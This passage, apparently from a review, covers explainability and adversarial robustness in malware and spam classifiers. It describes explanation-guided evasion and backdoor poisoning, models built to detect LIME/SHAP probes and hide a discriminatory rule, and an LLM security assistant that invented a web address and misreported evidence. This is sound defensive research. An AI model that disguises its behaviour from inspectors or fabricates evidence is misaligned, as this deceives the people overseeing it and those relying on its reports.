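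If the detectors were retrained, some of the credit moved because they actually used the copies. Suppose a new detector bases half of its entropy score on the original feature and half on the copy. Even interventional SHAP would then divide the credit equally, which would be correct. The measured loss of 49.5% fits this explanation and the formula equally well. The results with more copies fit this explanation better, because under the formula a feature with nine identical copies would lose 90% of its credit, so the attributions apparently followed what the trees used.

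A cleaner test would keep the trained detector unchanged and calculate conditional attributions with the copies included. The researchers could then change only the copies. If the detector's score stayed the same, any credit the copies received would have come from the explanation method.

Even if the detectors were retrained, the test is a warning against reading attributions one at a time. A low attribution for entropy doesn't mean that a detector is insensitive to packing, because related features may have received the rest of the credit. The XGBoost results also suggest that arbitrary choices during training can change which feature gets the credit without affecting accuracy.

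### Using attributions to evade a detector

Attackers can run the same explanation methods as defenders. In *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attacker could use attributions to choose which parts of a malicious program to change. The researchers, from the security company Deep Instinct, targeted the standard EMBER model.

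Rosenberg and colleagues attacked a detector without seeing any explanation of its verdicts. They trained a neural network as a substitute and used attributions to find the features that most influenced the substitute's verdict on a file. They then changed the ones that don't affect how the program runs, such as the timestamp, and could see whether the target still flagged the file. This approach depends on the two detectors relying on similar features, which they call "transferability of explainability".

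They tried four attribution methods and gave the attacker three levels of knowledge. To measure how well the two detectors' feature rankings agreed, they used a form of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the most important features. This measure is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| What the substitute shared with the target | Agreement between rankings | Evasion using attributions | Evasion using a random ranking |
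|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and features | 0.997–0.998 | 37.7% | 36.4% |
| Features only | 0.962–0.981 | 34.4–35.1% | 11.5% |
| About a third of the features | 0.923–0.934 | 34.0–34.4% | 0.1% |

The evasion rates are for malicious files that the target originally flagged. Attribution-guided attacks changed fewer than four features on average, so an attacker could avoid making the file look unusual in many ways at once. All four attribution methods worked about equally well.

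The agreement between rankings is surprisingly high. Warnecke and colleagues had found much less overlap between explanations of a network and of its copy, though they used a different measure. Three of the four attribution methods need a neural network, but the target was made of decision trees, and Rosenberg and colleagues don't explain how they applied those methods to it. The evasion rates are better evidence, because they depend only on the target's classifications.

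The attributions' contribution is harder to judge. When the substitute shared the target's data and features, using attributions raised the evasion rate by little more than one percentage point over a random ranking. Their advantage in the other two rows is large mainly because the random ranking did so badly. But a random ranking contains no information about the training data, so it isn't clear why using different data should reduce its success rate from 36.4% to 11.5%. In the last row, many of the attacker's features had no effect on the target, which would explain part of the decline but hardly a rate as low as one in a thousand. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker with a rough substitute can evade this detector about a third of the time, but weaker evidence that attributions are the reason.

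### Using attributions to poison the training data

An attacker may also be able to influence what a detector learns. Security companies collect many of their training files from services where anyone can submit a program, and often label them with the verdicts of existing antivirus products. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied an attacker who submits harmless programs that all contain the same unusual combination of feature values. The antivirus products correctly label them as harmless. A detector trained on these programs learns to associate the combination with harmless software, and the attacker later adds it to malware.

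The attacker deliberately creates a spurious feature. The attacker uses SHAP to find features that strongly influence the detector, and values of those features for which the existing evidence is weak or already points to harmlessness.

Severi and colleagues first let the attacker set any feature to any value that occurred in harmless files. They added 6,000 poisoned files to the EMBER training data, 1% of the set, and used a combination of eight of the 2,351 features. The LightGBM detector then caught less than 3% of malware containing the combination, although an unpoisoned detector had caught all of it. Its accuracy on other files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have alerted the company.

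A neural network was harder to poison. It still caught about 5% of the altered malware with 32 features in the combination, and the attacker needed 128 features to reduce the detection rate below 1%.

The attacker didn't need the company's own detector. Severi and colleagues chose a combination of 16 features by explaining the neural network, then used it against the LightGBM detector, whose recall on the altered malware fell by about 82%. In another test, limiting the attacker to a fifth of the training data changed the result by about four percentage points.

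Real files impose much tighter limits. Many of EMBER's features come from hashing, which makes them very hard to set to a chosen value, and others can't change independently. Severi and colleagues' software could edit only 17 features in ordinary Windows programs. The table shows how often the LightGBM detector still caught the altered malware when 1% of its training data was poisoned. In the last column, the defender first filtered the training data with an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual examples.

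| Attacker's choice of values | Malware caught after poisoning | Malware caught after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Influential features, with common values that are weak evidence either way | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| A combination already common in harmless files | 83.2% | 83.7% |

The more effective attack was also easier to remove. The filter found all 6,000 poisoned files, but it also discarded 11,480 genuine harmless ones. In the less effective attack, the poisoned files had feature values that blended in with ordinary software, and the filter found only 204 of them. Two other defences did no better at isolating that attack. An attacker can therefore avoid the filter, but must accept a weaker effect or poison more of the data.

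Knowing which features matter helped the defender as well as the attacker, because the filter worked only when Severi and colleagues limited it to the 32 most important features. When it used the whole feature vector, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

The researchers ran samples of the successfully edited programs in a test environment. Between 61% and 66% of the malicious programs were still malicious, and all the harmless ones remained harmless. The researchers estimate that an attacker could use up to 75% of ordinary harmless files and 47% of malware, which is more than enough for an attack that needs only a small share of the training data.

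The attack also worked on detectors for other kinds of file. A PDF detector caught 21.1% of the altered malware on average with 1.5% of its training data poisoned, and an Android detector caught 42.9% with 2% poisoned. But all three strategies that Severi and colleagues compared on Windows files used SHAP, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse an attacker would do with a simpler measure of importance. They note that decision trees have such a measure built in.

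### Models that hide what they use

Someone who builds a model can also design it to mislead the people who check it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a model can recognize the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP give it and treat them differently. Let *f* be the rule that the builder wants to hide and *d* a decoy rule that uses an innocent feature. The model gives

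*f*(*x*) if *x* looks like real data, and *d*(*x*) otherwise.

The model follows the hidden rule on real inputs, but the explanation is based mostly on the decoy. This exploits the weakness in interventional SHAP that Mohseni and colleagues describe, because altered copies are easy to recognize when they combine values that rarely occur together.

Slack and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets, covering criminal defendants, crime in US communities, and loan applicants. Their hidden rules used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The table shows how often the explanation no longer ranked the hidden feature first when the decoy used a single feature, and how often the disguised model agreed with the hidden rule on real inputs.

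| Data | LIME deceived | Agreement | SHAP deceived | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loans | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

In one LIME explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero and the decoy's from zero to 0.42. SHAP was harder to deceive with a two-feature decoy, which succeeded for 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP attributions add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several features.

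Hiding from SHAP also made the disguised model less faithful to its hidden rule, which it departed from a quarter of the time on the communities data. Customers would quickly notice a malware detector that made mistakes that often. But the features of Windows programs depend on one another so strongly that altered copies might be easier to recognize, and a disguised detector might then depart from its rule less often. None of the three datasets concerned security, so this is a guess.

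The threat here comes from the supplier of a detector, not from a malware author. A vendor could, for example, hide that its product accepts any file with a particular company's signature. *SHLIME* (2025), a later paper on countering such models, assumes the same situation, in which customers and regulators can query a model but not inspect it. A company that explains its own detector has little reason to worry about this unless it bought or downloaded the model from someone else.

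Reviewers who have the network's weights can use integrated gradients, which doesn't depend on randomly altered copies. Slack and colleagues did not test gradient methods, but they cite research by Dombrowski and colleagues, who could alter an image's attributions almost at will by changing the image in ways people couldn't see. Bhusal and colleagues mention work on explanation methods that guarantee a degree of resistance to such attacks. Reviewers with the weights can also search the model itself for a component that separates real inputs from altered ones.

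### Whether to disclose explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that people who call for more interpretable classifiers should consider that these may be more vulnerable to attack. They had in mind Cynthia Rudin's argument that people should use models they can understand for important decisions, instead of trying to explain ones they can't. The usual reply is that attackers can train a substitute model and explain that one instead, so secrecy gives little protection.

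The experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues supports the reply better than the warning. Their target published no explanations, yet the attacker evaded it about 34% of the time with different training data and only a third of the features in common. Sharing all the data and features raised the evasion rate by less than four percentage points. The researchers didn't compare an interpretable detector with an opaque one, which would have tested their claim directly.

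EMBER is unusually easy to imitate because its features and data are public. An attacker who doesn't know what a commercial product measures may build a poor substitute. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that their poisoning attack depends on knowing the feature space, but think attackers can partly guess it from the structure of program files. An attacker can also learn some of what a product measures from an explanation that lists the most influential features.

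Exact SHAP attributions would reveal even more, because their total rises and falls with the file's score. An attacker who would otherwise see only a verdict could tell whether each change had helped. For a linear detector, the attributions can also reveal the weights. In the earlier example, an unused import had an attribution of −0.18 when it was in the file and +0.02 when it was absent, and the difference is its weight, −0.2.

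Explanations can also leak private information. Bhusal and colleagues cite research in which an attacker used a model's explanations to reconstruct much of its training data, which would be serious for a mail filter trained on customers' messages. They suggest differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, but warn that improving privacy, accuracy or explainability can worsen the others.

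These risks have to be weighed against what outsiders gain from a published explanation. Customers might use one to spot an irrelevant feature, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the word "Posting". But the results of Slack and colleagues suggest that a reassuring explanation is poor evidence if the vendor has something to hide, at least when the customer can only query the model. An independent reviewer with confidential access to the model and its training data could check far more without giving attackers the same information.

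Developers who compute attributions for their own detectors and keep the results private take almost none of these risks. They also have good reason to compute them, since attackers can run the same analysis on a substitute model. Publishing exact attributions for every file is much harder to justify, especially for a product whose features are not already known.

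## What security analysts do with explanations

An analyst dealing with a live alert usually has only minutes, while a developer studying a detector's mistake can take as long as necessary. Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems, work through a queue of automated alerts, closing the false ones and passing the rest on for investigation. Nearly all the alerts can be false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At eight minutes per alert, analysts there would spend more than 1,300 hours for each alert linked to a real attack. Some analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert or by skimming for those a tool rates as severe.

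Suppose a detector flags a file and the top line of its explanation is "byte entropy +0.3", meaning that the file's entropy raised the score by 0.3. To make a decision, the analyst needs a claim about behaviour, such as "this program unpacks hidden code when it runs". Ordinary installers often have high entropy too, so even a reliable attribution only suggests where to start. Someone still has to find the compressed part of the file and work out what the program does with it.

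### What practitioners expect

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, including analysts, team leads and developers of security tools, for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023). The researchers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help. Fifteen participants liked the idea of highlighting the features that most influenced a verdict. Sixteen liked the idea of showing similar past cases, 16 the history of the flagged object, and 14 a confidence score.

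Only three participants had already used a security tool that highlighted features, so most were predicting how useful one would be. In the researchers' example, the model had flagged a file because it contacted servers that attackers were known to use. This explanation was unusually easy to interpret because it already described behaviour. Participants who found it helpful might not find an explanation based on byte entropy helpful.

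Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the security event. A confidence score might help with checking the model, but nobody mentioned one for understanding the event. Some worried that explanations would create more work, or that a wrong one would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. One participant didn't know anyone who acted on an alert without investigating it, which suggests that reading the explanation would be an extra task.

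Few participants considered resistance to adversarial attacks a key factor in choosing a tool. They generally thought machine learning was harder to evade than hand-written rules, because an attacker would need to understand the mathematics. Attackers don't always need that understanding. Finding the Cylance bypass took skill, but another attacker could have reused the strings without knowing anything about neural networks.

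### A tool that analysts rarely opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of an explanation tool on live alerts. Eleven analysts at a large company already used a classifier that rated PDF documents and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool used a version of SHAP for decision trees to show the ten most influential features, with red bars for evidence of malice and green bars for evidence of harmlessness. The researchers recorded how analysts used the software for 36 days before the tool's introduction and 43 days after.

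Analysts promoted 17 of the 2,834 alerts to events that needed further investigation. They opened an older explanation tool for two of the nine events before the change, and the new one for two of the eight after it. The reported results don't cover the other 2,817 alerts, some of which analysts might have closed with the help of an explanation.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues also report that the tool did not improve analysts' accuracy, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They compared analysts' decisions with the classifier's predictions and had no independent record of which files were malicious. Agreement with the classifier is a poor measure of accuracy, because an explanation that helped an analyst notice the classifier's mistake would reduce agreement. Analysts also opened explanations for only four events across both periods. They agreed with the classifier on three, and the classifier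 was uncertain about the fourth.

The tool was also easy to overlook because it was in a collapsed menu in a separate program. Some analysts said they hadn't used it because they had missed the training. Better placement might have helped, but Nyre-Yu and colleagues came to think the main problem was the tool's purpose. Analysts had to judge the file, and they could examine the file itself and the results from other tools. Working out why one of several detectors had flagged it was not necessarily a good use of their time. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that a tool's output has to suit its users' roles.

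The people who maintained the classifier were more interested. Their job was to find its mistakes, decide whether the files were really malicious, and choose which ones to add to the training data. In interviews, all three maintainers said the tool should show the classifier's confidence. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also suggest showing the total evidence for each verdict, because the top ten features account for only a small part of the score. In the earlier example with twenty unused imports, the totals would show much evidence for harmlessness that the top ten left out.

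### Trusting the output too much

An earlier study, not limited to security analysts, asked people to judge possibly malicious items with a model's help. According to Nyre-Yu and colleagues, participants often agreed with the model regardless of what the explanation showed, and the number of features shown made no significant difference. People who are given an explanation can therefore still rely mainly on the model's verdict.

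*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four types of explanation for an AI system's recommendations. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type. A counterfactual explanation described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. A hybrid explanation showed a confidence bar and let people open a short written rationale.

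| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Trust score (0–100) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 77.9 | 23% |

The difference between 65% and 82% is about 16 decisions out of 96. Every alert came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none. The tasks were also much shorter than typical investigations, and Rajhans warns that the results need confirming with more people in real operations centres.

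Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. Calibration means trusting a system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. Measuring calibration requires separate results for correct and incorrect recommendations, which Rajhans doesn't give. The higher accuracy might mean that people rejected more bad advice, or only that they followed more good advice.

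Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically, although the paper gives no separate accuracy figures for them. Its guidelines still recommend written rationales as the main explanation for junior analysts, with counterfactuals as a second step. That may be reasonable if junior analysts actually go on to use the counterfactuals.

A confidence score can mislead too if people forget the costs of different mistakes. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the rule that an analyst should escalate an alert when its probability of being malicious is at least

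*C*(false alarm) ÷ [*C*(false alarm) + *C*(missed attack)],

where *C* is the cost of each mistake. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. An alert with a 20% probability looks probably harmless but is well worth escalating. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the rule only in simulations, without analysts. A SHAP list doesn't give the analyst this probability unless the tool also displays it.

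### An assistant that showed its evidence

Analysts made much more use of the assistant described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The researchers deployed it in a university's security operations centre, where two of them worked as analysts while they built it. A language model read each alert, searched logs and outside sources, and drafted a report, but a person made the final decision.

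At first, the assistant presented its search results as text, which analysts were unwilling to rely on even when it was correct. One analyst repeated the searches by hand. One analyst wanted to see how the assistant had reached its conclusion. The researchers then made the software attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The language model couldn't create these images, although it could invent a sentence about a search result.

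Analysts used the assistant on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on another 105 in the two months after it. The timing suggests that the screenshots mattered, but analysts also had longer to get used to the assistant and could write their own instructions for it. The three earlier tickets are too few for a good comparison.

Analysts reused at least some of the assistant's text on 91% of the 108 tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. The assistant rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those were about the same kind of network tunnel. Analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels, but none of the assistant's sources contained that information.

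Analysts also found some of the assistant's mistakes. One alert included a link to a known malware sample only as background, but the assistant reported the sample as if it had been on the computer. In another alert, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst discovered by asking where the address had come from. The analysts asked for raw evidence six times and for an explanation only once, possibly because the software already displayed each step of its investigation.

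Banstola and colleagues take these discoveries as a sign that analysts stayed alert. But nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so we don't know how many mistakes the analysts missed. They were experienced and had been told to treat the assistant as decision support, which probably encouraged caution. Towards the end, one analyst said they no longer worked on tickets without the assistant.

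Unlike feature attributions, the screenshots contain evidence about the case, but they can still be misleading. A screenshot may accurately show that a reputation service has no adverse record of a web address that the attacker registered only that morning.

### Attributions rewritten as prose

A language model can also turn attributions into sentences. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* describes a system that does this for the standard EMBER model. The system adds up the SHAP values within each of nine feature groups, such as strings and imports. It then gives the file's score, its label and the five most influential groups to a small language model, which writes a paragraph based on them.

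Grouping could reveal the twenty unused imports by combining their small attributions. But the language model might describe them as "reasonable imports", a phrase the paper uses for an ordinary harmless file. An analyst could then take the attacker's additions as a good reason to clear the file, even though the attributions would be faithful.

The prose can't add evidence about the file, because the language model never receives the file. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

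*I*(file; prose) ≤ *I*(file; prompt).

Two files with the same score, label and feature groups would produce the same prompt, even if one were an installer and the other malware. The language model can add general knowledge, such as the fact that high entropy often comes from compression. This could help a trainee understand the feature groups, but it doesn't show what the compressed data are for.

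In a sample explanation, the EMBER model had scored a file at 0.000001, which rates it as almost certainly harmless. The generated text nevertheless said that two of the file's sections had high entropy, "indicating secrecy", which entropy doesn't measure. The paper's description of the prompt doesn't mention the number of high-entropy sections. The prompt may have contained more than the paper describes, or the language model may have made the number up, and an analyst couldn't tell which from the explanation.

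The researchers evaluated explanations for 50 files by comparing them with text generated from SHAP values, without having analysts assess them. Their best model scored only 0.017 for shared word sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.754 for similarity of meaning. They attribute the low score to the many valid ways of wording an explanation. However, explanations with opposite meanings, such as "strings raised the score" and "strings lowered the score", might still score as similar.

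Software could catch a reversed sign or a wrong number by comparing each sentence of the explanation with the attributions. It couldn't check a claim about what the file does that way, because the attributions don't describe behaviour. Someone would have to examine the file, which is the work the explanation was supposed to reduce. The system could at least show the original attributions beside the prose and label general remarks as background.

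Hahn and colleagues describe an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote on its own often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model could be more readable and consistent, and take less effort.

### Whether explanations help people catch altered files

None of these studies tested whether explanations help people catch adversarial examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people to identify altered text, but didn't show them explanations of a classifier's output. We therefore don't know whether an analyst with a SHAP list would catch more evasive malware than one without it.

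If the detector judges an altered file harmless, it may not raise an alert, and nobody will read the explanation unless another tool or a suspicious colleague draws attention to the file. Files rated benign can still reach analysts. In the field study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, the classifier had rated the file as benign in 11 of the 17 promoted events. Analysts agreed with it in ten of these, and in the eleventh they had not opened the explanation.

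An analyst who does open an explanation might still draw the wrong conclusion. A long list of ordinary imports could mean that the program is ordinary or that someone added them to disguise it. Recognising the second possibility requires some knowledge of how evasion works.

A useful experiment would give analysts malicious files that had evaded a detector, along with harmless files that it had classified correctly. All of them would see the detector's verdicts, but only half would also see explanations. The researchers would count how many wrong verdicts each group corrected and how many correct verdicts it overturned. Some of the harmless files should have unusual combinations of imports. Otherwise, analysts could do well by treating anything unusual as an attack, which would cause too many false alarms in a real queue.

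## Changing what the classifier relies on

An explanation of why a detector failed can help an analyst overturn a single wrong verdict, but it can also help a developer change the detector. The developer might correct the training labels, replace some features, limit how the model uses them, or add altered files to the training data. Each of these changes has a drawback, usually lower accuracy on ordinary files, and attackers can still look for ways to evade the changed detector.

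### Finding a shortcut and removing it

In *Mind the Gap*, Smith, Carbajal and colleagues (2020) describe how they repaired a classifier for detecting malware that uses the Windows registry, a database of settings, to start itself whenever the computer starts. They collected about 136,000 distinct registry entries from a company's computers and 200 more by running known malware in a test environment. They labelled an entry harmless if it occurred on many computers and malicious if malware had modified it. A model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.99, so it almost always ranked a malicious entry above a harmless one.

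The model's results seemed too good to be useful, so Smith and colleagues examined the data more closely. Entries found on many computers mostly pointed to Windows's own folders, while most of the malware's entries pointed elsewhere. A rule that only checked whether the words "windows", "system" and "program" were missing had an AUC of 0.85. The model had apparently learned to tell system folders from other folders. They then relabelled the data so that every entry malware hadn't modified counted as harmless, however rare it was. The keyword rule's AUC fell to 0.53, close to guessing, but the model's fell only to 0.96.

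The keyword rule worked as an explanation because anyone could read it and see that it had little to do with malice. It also gave the researchers a way to test the repair, but it can't rule out other shortcuts in the new model. All the malicious entries still came from the test environment, so the model could be identifying them by any peculiarity of that environment. Smith and colleagues think 0.96 is probably still optimistic.

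They could have deleted the folder names from the data instead, but deleting a feature often makes a model rely on a related one. Suppose a linear model, trained by least squares, uses unusual section names with weight *w*ₛ and section entropy with weight *w*ₑ. Both features have an average of zero and a variance of one, and their correlation is *r*. If the developer deletes the section names and retrains the model, the weight on entropy becomes

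*w*ₑ + *r* × *w*ₛ.

With *w*ₛ = 0.5, *w*ₑ = 0.1 and *r* = 0.8, the new weight on entropy is 0.5, so the detector now relies on it as heavily as it did on section names.

Deleting any one group of features from a malware classifier would probably reduce its accuracy only slightly, because the other groups carry much the same information. Smith and colleagues reproduce results from a Microsoft collection of nine malware families, where researchers trained a separate model on each group of features. The model trained on byte counts put 98.1% of files in the right family, the one trained on entropy 98.6%, and the one trained on section characteristics 99.0%. Even a model that used only the file's size and the address of its first byte got 85% right, compared with 11% for guessing.

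Deleting a feature helps only if the features the classifier then relies on are harder for an attacker to change. The developer has to examine the model again after retraining, and SHAP may make that harder by splitting credit among correlated features. It may be better to start by asking what an attacker can do to each feature.

### Detectors that ignore reassuring features

Attackers usually add features because removing them can break the program. A monotone detector makes additions useless, because its score can never fall when a feature's value rises. The proof takes one line. If the attacker can only raise feature values, then φ(*z′*) ≥ φ(*z*) in every entry, so

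*h*(φ(*z′*)) ≥ *h*(φ(*z*)) ≥ *t*,

and the detector still flags the file.

For a linear scorer, this means having no negative weights. The twenty unused imports that lowered a score from +2 to −2 would each have a weight of zero or more, so the score would stay at +2 or rise. But features typical of harmless programs could no longer lower those programs' scores either. Suppose a harmless installer scores +2.5 for its compressed code and −3 for its ordinary imports. A normal detector gives it −0.5 and clears it, while a monotone one gives it +2.5 and raises a false alarm. Raising the threshold would prevent the false alarm, but the detector would then miss some malware.

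In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built a monotonic malware detector from decision trees. They first judged how easily an attacker could change each kind of feature, and in which direction. A signature from a trusted company is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so they treated a missing signature as suspicious. A program can load the same function in two ways, so they merged the two features to stop an attacker from gaining by switching. They dropped features that an attacker could change in either direction, including entropy, header metadata and network addresses. This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

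Their data came from programs submitted to VirusTotal between 2011 and 2014. In the more realistic of two kinds of test, they trained their monotonic detector on scans made before a chosen date and tested it on later ones. Averaged over five test periods, it flagged 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false alarms, while an ordinary detector with all the features flagged 74.6% with 0.9%. Incer and colleagues describe the difference of about 13 percentage points as detection given up for security, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from monotonicity and how much from the missing features.

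A company can avoid most of this drawback by running both detectors and flagging a file if either one does. One such combination caught 73% of malware with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, and attackers can't get those files past it with the changes that Incer and colleagues allow. The ordinary detector caught another 17%, which attackers might still be able to disguise.

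Microsoft has used monotone models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus product since late 2018. It reports that they detect less malware overall but catch some that the other models miss. In a post published soon after the Cylance bypass became public, the company pointed out that added strings can raise a monotone model's score but not lower it, and reported that one of its monotone models was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how much trouble these models caused customers by flagging harmless files.

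The proof doesn't cover an attacker who removes a suspicious feature or disguises it from the extraction software. Many of the features that Incer and colleagues kept come from running the program in a test environment. Malware that detects the environment and does nothing harmful there will show fewer suspicious file operations, so its score may fall. Incer and colleagues also assumed that attackers couldn't get a signature from a trusted signer, but Microsoft describes criminals who impersonated registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates. Microsoft's monotone models avoid this problem because they don't treat a signature as evidence that a file is safe.

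*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to products that watch a program while it runs. Adding lines to the log of the program's actions can never lower the estimated probability that it is malicious, so an attacker can't hide harmful actions by adding pointless ones. A product can also stop the program as soon as the probability crosses the threshold, because later actions can't bring it back down.

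### Features that malware needs

Some features are hard to remove because the malware needs them. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. A PDF that attacks its reader through a script, for example, must contain the script and the structure that leads to it.

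Statistics from ordinary files can't identify conserved features, because a feature can predict malice without the attack depending on it. Tong and colleagues give the example of whether a PDF names an author. Attackers often don't bother to fill this in, so it may help to predict malice, but they could easily start. Harmless documents may also contain the same structures that a malicious script depends on, so a conserved feature can be a poor predictor. It is useful because it is connected to what the file does, which is also what a human analyst would look for.

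Tong and colleagues used conserved features to improve adversarial training. They trained a detector, altered malicious training examples to evade it, added the successful attacks to the training data and retrained. They repeated the attack and retraining for up to ten rounds. In one version, they altered the PDF documents themselves and ran the results to check that these were still malicious. In the other, they changed only the feature vectors, which is much faster but may produce vectors that no working document could have.

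The detectors SL2013 and its successor Hidost record how a document's parts connect. PDFRate uses features of a document's content and metadata. Tong and colleagues tested a reimplementation of PDFRate with the 135 features that are publicly documented. The table shows the share of 100 malicious documents for which an automated attack on the real file failed.

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on altered vectors | Retrained on altered documents |
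|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate with yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Training on altered feature vectors left SL2013 and Hidost with a large weakness. Tong and colleagues report that this training became effective when they stopped the simulated attacker from changing conserved features, so the training examples no longer included attacks that would have disabled the malware.

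The result in the last row surprised the researchers. They had replaced each PDFRate number with a record of whether it was zero. The attack then failed every time, and accuracy on ordinary documents barely fell. They don't explain why in detail, but a plausible reason is that adding more of something already in the document no longer changes the vector. Discarding information may therefore be a simple fix when the attacker can manipulate it more easily than the detector can use it. However, the result comes from one attack tool, and another might find different weaknesses.

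Retraining on real documents hardly affected how SL2013 and Hidost performed on ordinary files, but retraining on altered feature vectors noticeably reduced Hidost's recall at false-alarm rates below 1%, the range that matters most in practice. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) also cites earlier work in which retraining on adversarial examples drastically increased false alarms.

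### Attacks that the training did not include

Adversarial training tries to find a model with a low average error after the worst allowed change to each input:

minimise E[max over δ in Δ(*x*) of the error on *x* + δ].

Δ(*x*), the set of allowed changes, largely determines what the detector can withstand. If the attack used in training never includes a particular kind of change, the model isn't trained to resist it.

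Tong and colleagues tested their retrained detectors against several other attacks. Detectors retrained on real documents had resisted the attack used in training almost every time, but were fragile against the others. Detectors trained on altered vectors, with the conserved features fixed, held up well against all of them, including attacks that disguised conserved features from the extraction software. A broad, partly unrealistic set of changes therefore prepared the detectors better for new attacks than a realistic but narrow one. A defender who tested only the original attack could have chosen the wrong method.

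The changes allowed in training can be broad and still reflect how features vary together. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* uses each feature's importance and its correlations with other features to decide how far the simulated attacker can change it. The researchers report that this makes malware classifiers, credit-risk models and spam filters more robust to realistic attacks than training that allows the same change to every feature.

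Retraining also depends on correct labels. A company that labels new files with antivirus verdicts will label some evasive malware harmless, because the antivirus products missed it. Košťál and Jureček tested this in 2026 by adding altered malware with harmless labels to a detector's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the evasion rate against the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. This is close to a worst case, because all the added files had the wrong label, but it shows that retraining on adversarial examples can make a detector easier to evade if nobody checks their labels.

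Lowd and Meek did not test their retrained spam filters against a spammer who looked for new good words, and Tong and colleagues' results suggest that such a test can make a defence look better than it is. A fairer test would let the attacker adapt to the retrained filter and try kinds of change absent from the filter's training data, such as paraphrases written by people.

### Cleaning text before classification

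Software can undo some changes to text before the classifier sees them, so handling them doesn't require a better model. Let *N* be a cleaning step that removes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones. If *N*(*z′*) = *N*(*z*), the classifier receives the same text and gives the same score. In the earlier restaurant review, replacing the lookalike letter would restore the word "wonderful" and raise the score from −0.8 back to +1.2.

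This guarantee is as strong as the one for monotone detectors, but it applies only to changes that the cleaning step reverses. Cleaning can also damage legitimate text. Removing invisible characters would alter some Persian words, which use one to stop letters from joining, and replacing every Cyrillic lookalike would garble a Russian message. A safer rule would replace lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets.

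Cleaning can destroy evidence too. A bank's name with one Cyrillic letter is a strong sign of phishing, but the cleaned version looks genuine. The software could give the filter the number of corrections as a separate feature, which the filter could use only to raise the score. The sender then couldn't benefit from the disguise.

Spelling correction works similarly but makes more mistakes, because unusual names and technical terms can resemble misspellings. Synonyms are even harder to handle, because a cleaning step would have to sort words into groups and treat every word in a group as the same, and small differences in meaning add up. "Gripping" is close to "tense", and "tense" is close to "nervous", but "gripping" and "nervous" mean different things. Larger groups leave the attacker fewer synonyms to exploit, but they also make the classifier lose more of the distinctions that readers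 care about.

Cleaning can discard text that the formatting hides, but it does little about good words that the sender adds in plain view.

### Spreading the weight over many features

Limiting the influence of each feature forces an attacker to change more features. Suppose a file scores +2 and the most helpful import the attacker can add has a weight of −0.5. Four such imports would bring the score to zero. If training limits every negative weight to −0.1, the attacker needs at least twenty.

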